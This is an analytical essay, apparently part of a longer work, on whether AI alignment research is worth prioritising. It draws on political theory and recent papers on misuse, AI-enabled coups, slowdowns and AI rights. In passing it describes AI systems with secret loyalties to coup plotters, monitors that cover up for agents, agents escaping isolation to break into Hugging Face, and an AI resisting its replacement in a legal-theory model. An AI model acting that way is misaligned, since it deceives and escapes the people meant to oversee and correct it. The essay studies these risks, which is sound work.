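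Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Static alignment means that a system's goals match a group's goals now, and dynamic alignment means that they keep matching as the group's goals change. If a law-abiding government trained an AI and later decided to arrest its opponents, a statically aligned AI might not help, whereas a dynamically aligned one would. But if the government's goals changed for the better, the static AI would keep the old ones and might have to be stopped by force.

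In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques do increase the risk of misuse. The techniques are general, so the same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse can teach it to stop refusing. Representation engineering, for example, alters patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and can make the model more or less honest. A user who can only send messages has to trick the model, but its designers can retrain it, and a government might force them to. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

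To use invented numbers, suppose alignment research cuts the risk of takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total falls from 11% to 7%, so the research is worth doing. If the risk of misuse rises to 12% instead, the total rises to 14%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim to know which case is closer to the truth, but they say alignment techniques might be worth using even if they always made misuse more likely.

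They also look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. One candidate is robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when somebody gives it strange or deceptive inputs. Another is AI control, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Neither is meant to give designers more precise control over a system's goals. They are more hopeful about social measures, such as reducing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, making companies liable for harm and checking who their customers are. These measures probably lower both risks, but more funding for alignment research does not if it goes to current techniques.

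A defender of alignment can answer that a well-aligned AI would refuse to be misused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly agree, since a superhuman system with a settled goal of resisting misuse ought to be very good at it. Refusing misuse is part of alignment, but customers may not want an assistant that turns them down. It also conflicts with another aim of alignment research, which is to build systems that let people correct them. If people can correct an AI's goals, the wrong people can change them, and if nobody can, a mistake in its idea of misuse will be permanent.

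### Seizing power with loyal AI

The most direct form of misuse is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. As with Amodei's drone army, the danger is that plotters would no longer need soldiers or government officials, who might refuse orders.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while the army or the civil service came to depend on them. Or a few people at an AI company might have sole access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

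In each case, the AI does what the plotters want. If an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, it would be perfectly aligned with that person, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses "aligned" to mean "safe".

The risk of an AI-assisted coup is less of a problem for the argument from power, which says only that the system's values matter. Whether a system helps with a coup or refuses depends on its values, and that could determine who governs. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups and to test for secret loyalties. They also want rules that stop any one person from controlling the best systems. Testing for secret loyalties is alignment research by most definitions, and a company whose own executives might want such a loyalty has little reason to fund it.

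The dangers of a coup and of AI takeover can also combine. Plotters who replaced the army with AI would have few people left to help them if the AI disobeyed. They would have to trust it completely, even if they had done little to check whether it was trustworthy.

### The climber who is going to fall

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have replied to Svarc's defence of alignment and still doubt that alignment will save humanity. Another objection is that safety work could be harmful because it succeeds for a while. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without the chalk she will break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher and the fall will kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

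They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't provide these safety measures.

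In this argument, a failure is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and don't extend it to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't allow it to become more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that having fewer disasters isn't enough, because that only postpones the first one and makes it bigger. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, since every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Similarly, a dart player may find it more than ten times as hard to hit a target a tenth of the size. Even if AI helped with safety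 as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

The argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI without safety measures is sure to fail and do 10 units of harm. With safety measures, it has a probability *p* of failing later and doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise never fails. The expected harm is then 100*p*, so the measures are worth having if *p* is below 10%. At 50% they are a bad idea, even though they prevent disaster half the time. A defender of safety work therefore needs reason to think either that the measures are likely to succeed permanently or that later failures wouldn't be so much worse.

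Mitigation means reducing the damage from a fall, as a safety net does. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that harm is harder to undo than to cause. But they admit that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because they help the climber up and give her something to grab when she slips. Some alignment work similarly helps with both prevention and mitigation. An AI that reliably stops when told to is less likely to start doing serious harm, and people can interrupt it sooner if it does.

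Holists look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain, as the attacks in the example are, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a large one.

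So a lot depends on what people would do after a small disaster. If they carried on building more powerful AI, the deaths would not have made anyone safer. AI companies continued to improve their models after the attack on Hugging Face, a far smaller failure that killed nobody. This is weak evidence that they would also continue after a disaster that killed thousands.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader said it overlooked that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause. A pause keeps the climber near the ground, so the third premise is false of a pause. Another reader accepted that the argument applied to their own alignment methods, but noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method. Withholding chalk won't keep the climber at four feet if she is going up anyway. This seems to be the best reply, and it also applies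 to Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up AI.

### Slowing down

More and more people inside AI companies want at least the ability to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They say that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the statement, it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

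Others want to go much further. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

It may seem odd that people who run AI companies want help to slow down, since they could just do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no single company can afford to brake alone. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated. These invented scores show how well a company does:

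| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and score 1 each, though they would have scored 3 each if both had slowed down. Now suppose an agreement takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing then scores 2 if the rival slows down and −1 if the rival races too, so slowing down is better either way. But nobody can impose the penalty without a way to find out who is racing, which is why the signatories care so much about tools for doing so.

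The scores may also make racing look too attractive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, could set off a war, or could lose control of the AI it built. If these dangers halve the scores for racing, to 2 and 0.5, a country should slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same, and otherwise race. The problem is then mostly trust. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They also quote Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he may be hard to persuade.

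Governments can already delay some releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to develop the next one. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is about automated AI development, which a ban on sales wouldn't necessarily slow.

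In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. The other two proposals need agreement from others, and governments are slow to agree. In his earlier essay on policy, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The slowness of governments is a good reason to want more time before powerful AI arrives, but it also makes that time harder to secure.

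A slowdown wouldn't make people safer if every company waited two years and then released the system it would have released anyway. People could spend some of the extra time on laws and defences, but they would have to spend some of it finding out what the systems value and how to change it. An agreed pace would also answer Nielsen's complaint that alignment work speeds up AI, because the work couldn't push development past that pace. A slowdown and alignment research therefore mostly support each other, though they compete when someone has to choose which to fund.

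### Restricting AI, sharing it and preparing for it

Companies could also leave AI systems' values as they are and restrict what the systems can do. A hospital might let an AI recommend treatments but not order drugs. This protects patients from the AI's mistakes as well as its bad values, and unlike alignment, it doesn't make the system more useful to a dictator. But restrictions can fail, as OpenAI's isolation of its agents did, and people drop them when they become expensive. Nobody can review everything that thousands of fast-working agents do, so companies will probably use other AI systems to monitor them. The monitors' values would then matter, because they determine whether a monitor covers up for the agents, which would be worse than having no monitor.

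Spreading power is the natural answer to coups. If many groups have equally good AI, none of them can easily overpower the rest. One way to do this is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that this helps independent safety researchers and spreads power, but also lets more people misuse the model and remove its safeguards. On Nielsen's view of dangerous technologies, that could be disastrous, because it takes only one group to use such a technology. Even so, he is "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open models, because outsiders can test them much more thoroughly. Someone who mainly fears a dictator may therefore want a model's weights published, while someone who mainly fears a small group of fanatics may want them kept private.

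Society could also become harder to damage if, for example, banks improved their computer security and laboratories checked who was ordering dangerous materials. Such measures work against both human and AI attackers, and they are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Nielsen accepts that people have usually fixed the problems of new technologies as they came up, but he fears that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond. He notes that a sceptic could reply that someone in 5000 BCE, told that people would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected disaster and failed to imagine democracy or the rule of law. But those institutions took thousands of years to develop.

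Few defenders of alignment think it is enough alone. Amodei, for example, also wants laws that require AI companies to be open about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). So the practical disagreement is mostly about how to divide money and talent. Nielsen's case for putting more of both outside AI companies is fairly strong, since those companies have far more money than the institutions meant to restrain them.

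Nielsen expects that his preferred alternatives, work on governance and defence, will increasingly need AI, and he admits that he struggles with this because it makes the AI companies stronger. Relying on AI for this work also means that its values still matter. A hospital that wants to protect its computers may ask an AI to search them for weaknesses, and an AI that is good at finding weaknesses is also good at exploiting them.

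## What political theories say about power and the values of those who hold it

People have argued for more than two thousand years about whether good government depends on the character of rulers or on limits on their power. The choice between improving AI systems' values and limiting their power is similar. Someone who thinks character matters most will find the argument from power natural, because it goes from a system's power to the need to work on its values. Someone who trusts limits will want to stop at the Power step and ask why anyone is letting the system have so much power.

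Suppose an AI runs a country well. The hospitals are good, the courts are fair, and the AI asks citizens what they want before it changes anything important. As far as anyone can tell, it sincerely wants them to do well. But nobody can remove it or switch it off, because it controls the power stations, the payment system and the army. Whether anything is wrong with this arrangement depends largely on which political theory you start from.

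### Rule by the wise

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned navigation. They dismiss the one man who studies the stars as a useless stargazer. Plato concludes that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers rule them. His philosophers train until they are fifty, and they own almost nothing so that they have little to gain from office.

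Plato would accept the Difference and Priority steps almost without change. Much of the *Republic* is about how to choose and educate rulers so that they want the right things, which is roughly what alignment researchers try to do with machines. He would object to letting capability alone lead to power, since being clever enough to seize a ship's helm doesn't make a sailor a navigator. But if the AI in the example is also wise, the *Republic* gives citizens little reason to complain that they can't remove it.

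Plato's later *Laws* includes a myth that fits the example even better. The god Cronus knew that no human could have unchecked power over everyone without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he appointed spirits, a better kind of being, to rule people, just as people rather than goats look after goats. Since no such spirits rule today, Plato's speaker says, people should obey laws instead. A defender of the AI could accept this reason for the rule of law and add that the AI is a better kind of being that could now rule as the spirits did.

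Plato's comparison of the state to a ship assumes that everyone on board wants to reach the same port. Citizens disagree about where to go, and skill at navigation can't settle that disagreement. They also have to recognise who is wise before they can give power to the wise, and an AI that only wanted power would have every reason to seem wise until it gained power.

### Limits on rulers

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in *Federalist 51* (1788), wrote that no government would be necessary if men were angels, and no controls on government would be necessary if angels governed men. Since neither is true, he wanted to divide power so that each branch of government had the means and the motive to resist the others. For example, a president can veto a law, and a legislature can refuse a president money. This works even if everyone involved is ambitious, so it depends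 less on their values. Madison still cared about character, and wrote in *Federalist 57* that a constitution should aim to find wise and virtuous rulers and keep them virtuous while they hold office.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. Popper thought that any answer, whether the wise, the workers or the people, encourages people to give those rulers unlimited power. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people get rid of a government without bloodshed.

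Liberals of this kind accept the Difference step, because there would be no need to limit bad rulers if their values made no difference. They reject the Priority step as it stands, and would prioritize ways to remove a ruler over research on the ruler's values. The AI in the example fails Popper's test even if it has never made a mistake, because citizens would have no peaceful way to correct one.

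But limits work only if somebody can enforce them. Madison's branches of government all consisted of humans with roughly similar abilities. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the independence of central banks is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. A legal power to override an AI is of little use to people who can't exercise it in practice. A parliament might have the right to dismiss the AI but never succeed in doing so, because the AI could persuade enough members to vote against dismissal every time.

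Several AI systems that shared a government could check one another. But if none of them cared about people, they might restrain each other without protecting any citizens. Limits on power therefore make any one ruler's values matter less, but they don't make values irrelevant.

### A kind master is still a master

Theorists in the republican tradition of political philosophy object to an AI having power over people, however well it behaves, because they define freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces this idea to Roman thought, in which a slave was unfree no matter how much the master allowed.

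On the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard definition, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow your interests as you see them. A master who never gives his slave an order therefore still dominates him, because he could interfere at will. Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) includes Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank you for locking up the drink.

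Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent AI. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. A pet with a kind owner can roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow argues that friendly AI would put everyone in this position, so people would lose their freedom even if alignment succeeded.

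Sparrow considers the reply that the AI might consult people and act on what they said. He thinks this would be enough only if people could stop the AI when they were not convinced, and their ultimate check on any government is the ability to overthrow it. Even if the AI were certain never to turn on people, they would not be safe from domination, because it still could if it wanted to. They would be safe only if its design made it unable to want to turn on them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and points out that a fixed idea of people's interests might turn out to be wrong.

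On this view, the AI in the example has turned its citizens into comfortable pets. Republicans can fully accept the Power step and agree that the AI's values affect citizens' health and wealth, but they deny that better values would make anyone free. They would normally turn first to institutional reform, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that reform has nothing to fix when domination comes from the gap in ability rather than the design of an institution. The remaining option is prevention, and Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

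Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's everyday test for freedom. Yet many people who dislike domination would still be glad if a perfectly good God existed. Luck also answers the worry that an AI unable to want certain things would not be a real agent, pointing out that most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun but are still agents. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he adds the example of an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere with humans, but so benevolent that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such aliens existed.

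A republican can answer that Luck defines God as good, whereas engineers would have to make the AI good and might make a mistake. That risk is a good reason not to build the AI, but the answer seems to concede that domination by something certain to be good might be acceptable. A republican who won't concede this has to say that God would make people less free, and then say how much health, peace and justice that freedom is worth. Sparrow shows that citizens of the AI's country would lack something valuable, but not that they would be worse off overall than citizens of a badly run democracy.

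### Trade and law between strangers

Market liberals think people with different values can live together if they respect each other's property and keep their promises. You can buy bread from a baker whose religion you think is absurd. The economist Robin Hanson extends this idea to machines in *Prefer Law to Values*. He argues that if you had to move to another country, you would look for one where you could prosper and be safe from theft, and you would care little how its people answered surveys about their values. He thinks people should judge robots the same way, and want capable ones that obey the law. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, choosing among them is more like picking a country to retire to, where you mainly need the locals to respect your savings.

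Hanson would put good law first, and he mostly rejects the Difference and Priority steps. But in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he denies saying that robots' values make no difference. He argues that worrying about how much their values differ overall distracts people from better ways to keep the peace, such as living among robots and sharing institutions with them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) turns a similar idea into a legal proposal. Under today's law, an AI system is its maker's property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, which gives the AI a reason to resist. In the paper's model, a moderately powerful AI and the humans around it face a prisoner's dilemma, like AI companies in a race, and each tries to disable the other first.

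Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this. People couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI became more capable, and they would lose whatever the AI gained from it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might offer computing power in return for a cancer cure, for example. Each trade benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to prefer peace to winning a conflict. The law can also use fines to deter an AI that has property to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, since these could quickly upset the balance between AI and people.

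An AI that was better than people at everything might still trade with them. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its machines, so that it can use every chip to find primes. But if it is short of energy, people are using energy it could use to find primes, and it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

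Even when peace is better than war for both sides, one side may get a much larger share of the resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer an equal split. But if, to use invented numbers, the AI would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 5%, the AI could expect 0.95 × 95%, or about 90%, from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but only if people accepted less than 10%. Trade would make the total larger, perhaps much larger, but the AI's strength would still affect how the two sides divided it.

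Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. An AI that runs a country may be nearly that powerful. A market liberal would ask whether the country's citizens can leave, whether they can take their business elsewhere, and whether the AI has to keep its contracts. If no one can remove the AI, it presumably keeps its contracts only because it chooses to.

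This leads to the most damaging reply to Hanson. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked why, if people can build robots to value obeying the law, they shouldn't give them other good values too. A reliable tendency to obey counts as a value, so anyone who trusts robots to obey the law when nobody can force them to has accepted the Difference step for at least one value. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that it would be far better to have an AI that wants you to do well than to trade with one that doesn't care. Market liberals have a stronger case while AI systems are weak enough to need customers and be deterred by courts.

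### Who owns the machine

Socialists and critical theorists would ask who owns AI and whom it serves. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that the misery machines brought to workers came from how capitalists used them, not from the machines themselves. The same loom could shorten every weaver's working day or put half of them out of work. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), the researcher Kate Crawford describes AI as an industry built on mines, data and badly paid labour, whose products ultimately serve people who are already powerful.

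On this view the Power step is wrong about who holds the power, because the power a company exercises through software belongs to the company. The Difference step is true, but it applies to owners. If engineers made the bank's loan-selling chatbot more honest and left the bank's incentives alone, the improvement might last only until the next update. Socialists would therefore prioritise changing ownership or control, perhaps through public ownership, cooperatives or stronger unions. Salib and Goldstein don't share this programme, but their description of the law supports part of the diagnosis. They say an AI company's leaders currently make essentially all the decisions about what happens to its systems.

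A socialist would be suspicious of the claim that the AI runs its country well, and would ask who decided what counts as running it well and who, if anyone, is collecting the profits. These are good questions, and alignment researchers who write only about "human values" can easily miss them.

If citizens jointly own an AI and share everything it produces, but can't switch it off, change it or sell it, they own it in name only. The ownership critique is strongest when AI systems do what their owners want. Once a system can defy its owner, a workers' cooperative needs to care about the system's values as much as a corporation does. Public ownership could also make it easier for a small group to seize power, if it put the best AI in the hands of whoever controlled the state.

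### Future humans will have different values too

Hanson has another objection, which is that people single out AI for a worry that applies to all their successors. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he argues:

1. Human culture is very flexible.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
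4. So people's descendants will probably soon have very different values, and they will be more powerful than people today.

If this happens fast enough, some people alive now will have to live among these descendants. Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly conquered the world would be less likely than a whole society of successors to respect old people's property. But he doesn't think it matters much whether successors come from metal and mathematics or from sex and parenting. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes people's willingness to "other" AIs, or treat them as alien, partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change.

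This is awkward for the argument from power because the Difference step isn't specific to machines. If power and unfamiliar values are enough to make research on AI values a priority, they also seem to justify research on how to control your great-grandchildren's values, which sounds sinister.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, questions whether AI systems will be as familiar as Hanson expects. Training may enable them to do human jobs without giving them anything like human values, and laws that protect people may stop working if AI systems have most of the force. He takes the claim about future humans more seriously. But if future humans' values would horrify people today, even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more influence over human values, and it doesn't follow that they should want less influence over AI.

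Hanson could point out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. A more useful question is whether the Greeks would approve of the change in values if they thought it through. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. But Hanson can't easily rely on this, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values.

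Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about control. In the next essay in his series, he notes that if every small difference in values were disastrous in the hands of an all-powerful ruler, people would have to fear one another as well as AI, and even themselves after reading a book that changed their minds. In practice, people with different values live together partly because none of them gets to be dictator. Seen this way, alignment is largely a Madisonian problem of balancing power. But Carlsmith doesn't think balance is enough. If agents who are indifferent to people hold nearly all the power, people will probably fare badly, however many such agents there are. Agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to hold all of it.

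A commenter on that essay objected to the stronger idea that every additional powerful agent with different values makes a person worse off. Population growth adds billions of people with different values and shrinks everyone's share of power, but the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. A commenter on the earlier essay said that AI systems might not band together against everyone else, just as clever people don't.

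Hanson is right that the Difference step applies to future humans, but the Priority step applies to them much less well, because any one group has far less influence over their values. Thousands of parents, teachers and friends shape a generation over decades, and no research team could do much to steer the result. An AI company decides how to train a model within months, and it can't avoid influencing the model's values, because even careless training shapes them. That doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. Carlsmith adds that AI training differs from creating a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

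### Whose values?

The argument from power gives Catholics, Marxists and people who want lower taxes a reason to care what a powerful system values, but they will want it to have different values.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes aligning the most powerful systems with "the will of humanity", defined as everyone's considered preferences across all possible futures. The paper represents this will as an enormous table with a row for each person. For a system that affects only one town, the proposal would probably use only the townspeople's rows. The paper takes no firm position on how to combine the rows into a decision, although much of politics is about how to do that.

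The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority voting can fail to settle which option a group prefers. Suppose the AI that runs a country can afford only one of a hospital, a railway and a tax cut. A third of citizens rank them in that order. Another third prefer the railway, then the tax cut, then the hospital. The rest prefer the tax cut, then the hospital, then the railway. Two thirds of citizens therefore prefer the hospital to the railway, two thirds prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two thirds prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whichever option the AI chooses, most people would have preferred a different one. If it holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, it can get any of the three results by choosing which two to compare first.

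The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who later led the work on AI assistants described above, addressed this kind of disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. People would still disagree about the true morality, so an AI that acted on it would be imposing one group's beliefs on everyone else. He discussed three ways to find fair principles.

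One way to choose values for a powerful AI is to look for those that many traditions already share, such as basic human rights. This rules out torture but leaves most ordinary government decisions open. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, devout or atheist. Philosophers have used this test for decades and still disagree about what people would choose. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure. This runs into Condorcet's problem, that majority preferences can form a cycle with no clear winner. It also requires someone to decide who gets a vote, when children, foreigners and future generations may all have to live with what the AI does.

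The five outlooks would handle this differently too. Plato would ask the wise, Popper would want an answer that voters can overturn, and a socialist would ask who funded the survey. Gabriel's approach seems most promising for people who must share one system, because it doesn't require them to agree about everything first. But people's views on what is fair change, so they need to be able to revise the answer, and in the country that the AI runs well, they can do so only with the AI's permission.

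## Whether the argument is itself a political ideology

The argument from power is meant to appeal to people of any political outlook. But some critics think it already contains a political outlook, or that people believe it for reasons of money or temperament.

### What "ideological" can mean

Someone who calls an argument ideological may mean that it serves somebody's interests. An AI company, for example, might attract investors by warning that its product could rule the world. The critic may instead mean that the argument presents a debatable outlook as neutral. For example, a traffic engineer who defines an efficient junction as one that saves drivers time has decided that pedestrians' time counts for less. Or the critic may mean that people hold the view for reasons other than evidence, such as loyalty to their friends or a wish to feel important.

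A hidden outlook directly affects whether an argument is sound, because it works as an extra premise that may be false. The arguer's interests and motives have no such direct effect. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks will earn money if you believe him, but that doesn't affect whether it leaks. Concluding that the roof is fine because he would profit is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for and against it.

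People's interests matter when you can't check what they tell you. Readers can check the logic of the argument from power themselves, but they have to trust AI companies for some of the evidence about Capability, such as how much research the companies' own models do. Money can also affect which arguments people hear. If donors paid a hundred philosophers to look for reasons to fear AI and nobody to look for reasons not to, the published arguments would be lopsided even if every philosopher was honest.

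### A choice that looks like a forecast

In a 2020 essay for *Wired*, "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology", the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl described AI as the belief that a small technical elite can and should build machines that become independent of people and eventually replace much of what people do. They accused the field of hiding this outlook. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which Weyl co-wrote, identifies the same belief in the mission statements of AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, aims to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

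Siddarth and colleagues argue that this aim concentrates power. If people judge a machine by how much it does without human help, its developers have a reason to spend as much as possible on the machine and involve as few people as possible. In one year, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly what Siddarth and colleagues estimate the Soviet planning agency Gosplan directed per employee in 1975.

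In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier adds that the belief hides the people whose work makes AI possible. Translators produce the text that translation programs learn from, but the profits go to whoever runs the computers, and people say the translators are "helping the AI". Lanier compares this to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it really serves an elite.

These critics are right that people choose what kind of AI to build, whereas the Capability step can make advanced AI sound inevitable. Siddarth and colleagues would rather see money go to tools that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. But if ideology makes a few rich companies determined to build autonomous systems, Capability and Power are more likely to be true. People would still need to know what values those systems have, just as people near a tower built out of vanity need to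 know whether it will stay up. The criticism is a stronger objection to Priority, because paying for a different kind of AI might do more good than studying the values of this kind.

Other critics object to how the argument describes AI. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the term in its title doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. The argument from power can still hold, since a program that scores defendants affects them whatever anyone calls it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) raise a harder problem in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think seeing large models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake, and describe them as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. If a model were like a library, the Difference step would apply only to the people who ran it. But unlike libraries, models now work alone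 on long tasks that companies give them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers.

### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the source of the belief in AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants technology to radically enhance human beings
- extropianism, an organised form of transhumanism from around 1990
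- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people
- cosmism, which wants to spread into space and re-engineer it
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future

Torres was a longtermist for years. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Torres traces transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. Torres also argues that people who fear AGI and people who want to speed it up share much the same vision of a digital, space-faring future, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru complains that effective altruists' money helped build companies such as Anthropic, so researchers like her can no longer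 ignore the movement. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, her paper with Torres concludes that the movement to build AGI still has many of the eugenicists' prejudices, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label reveals some of what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. An outsider can notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant visiting the United States would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry more about AI than about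 climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years.

Brennan goes too far in adding that philosophy hardly matters. Brennan's own example is an estimate that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. A longtermist might consider banning air travel on that basis, but someone who accepts the same estimate and cares mainly about people alive today might not.

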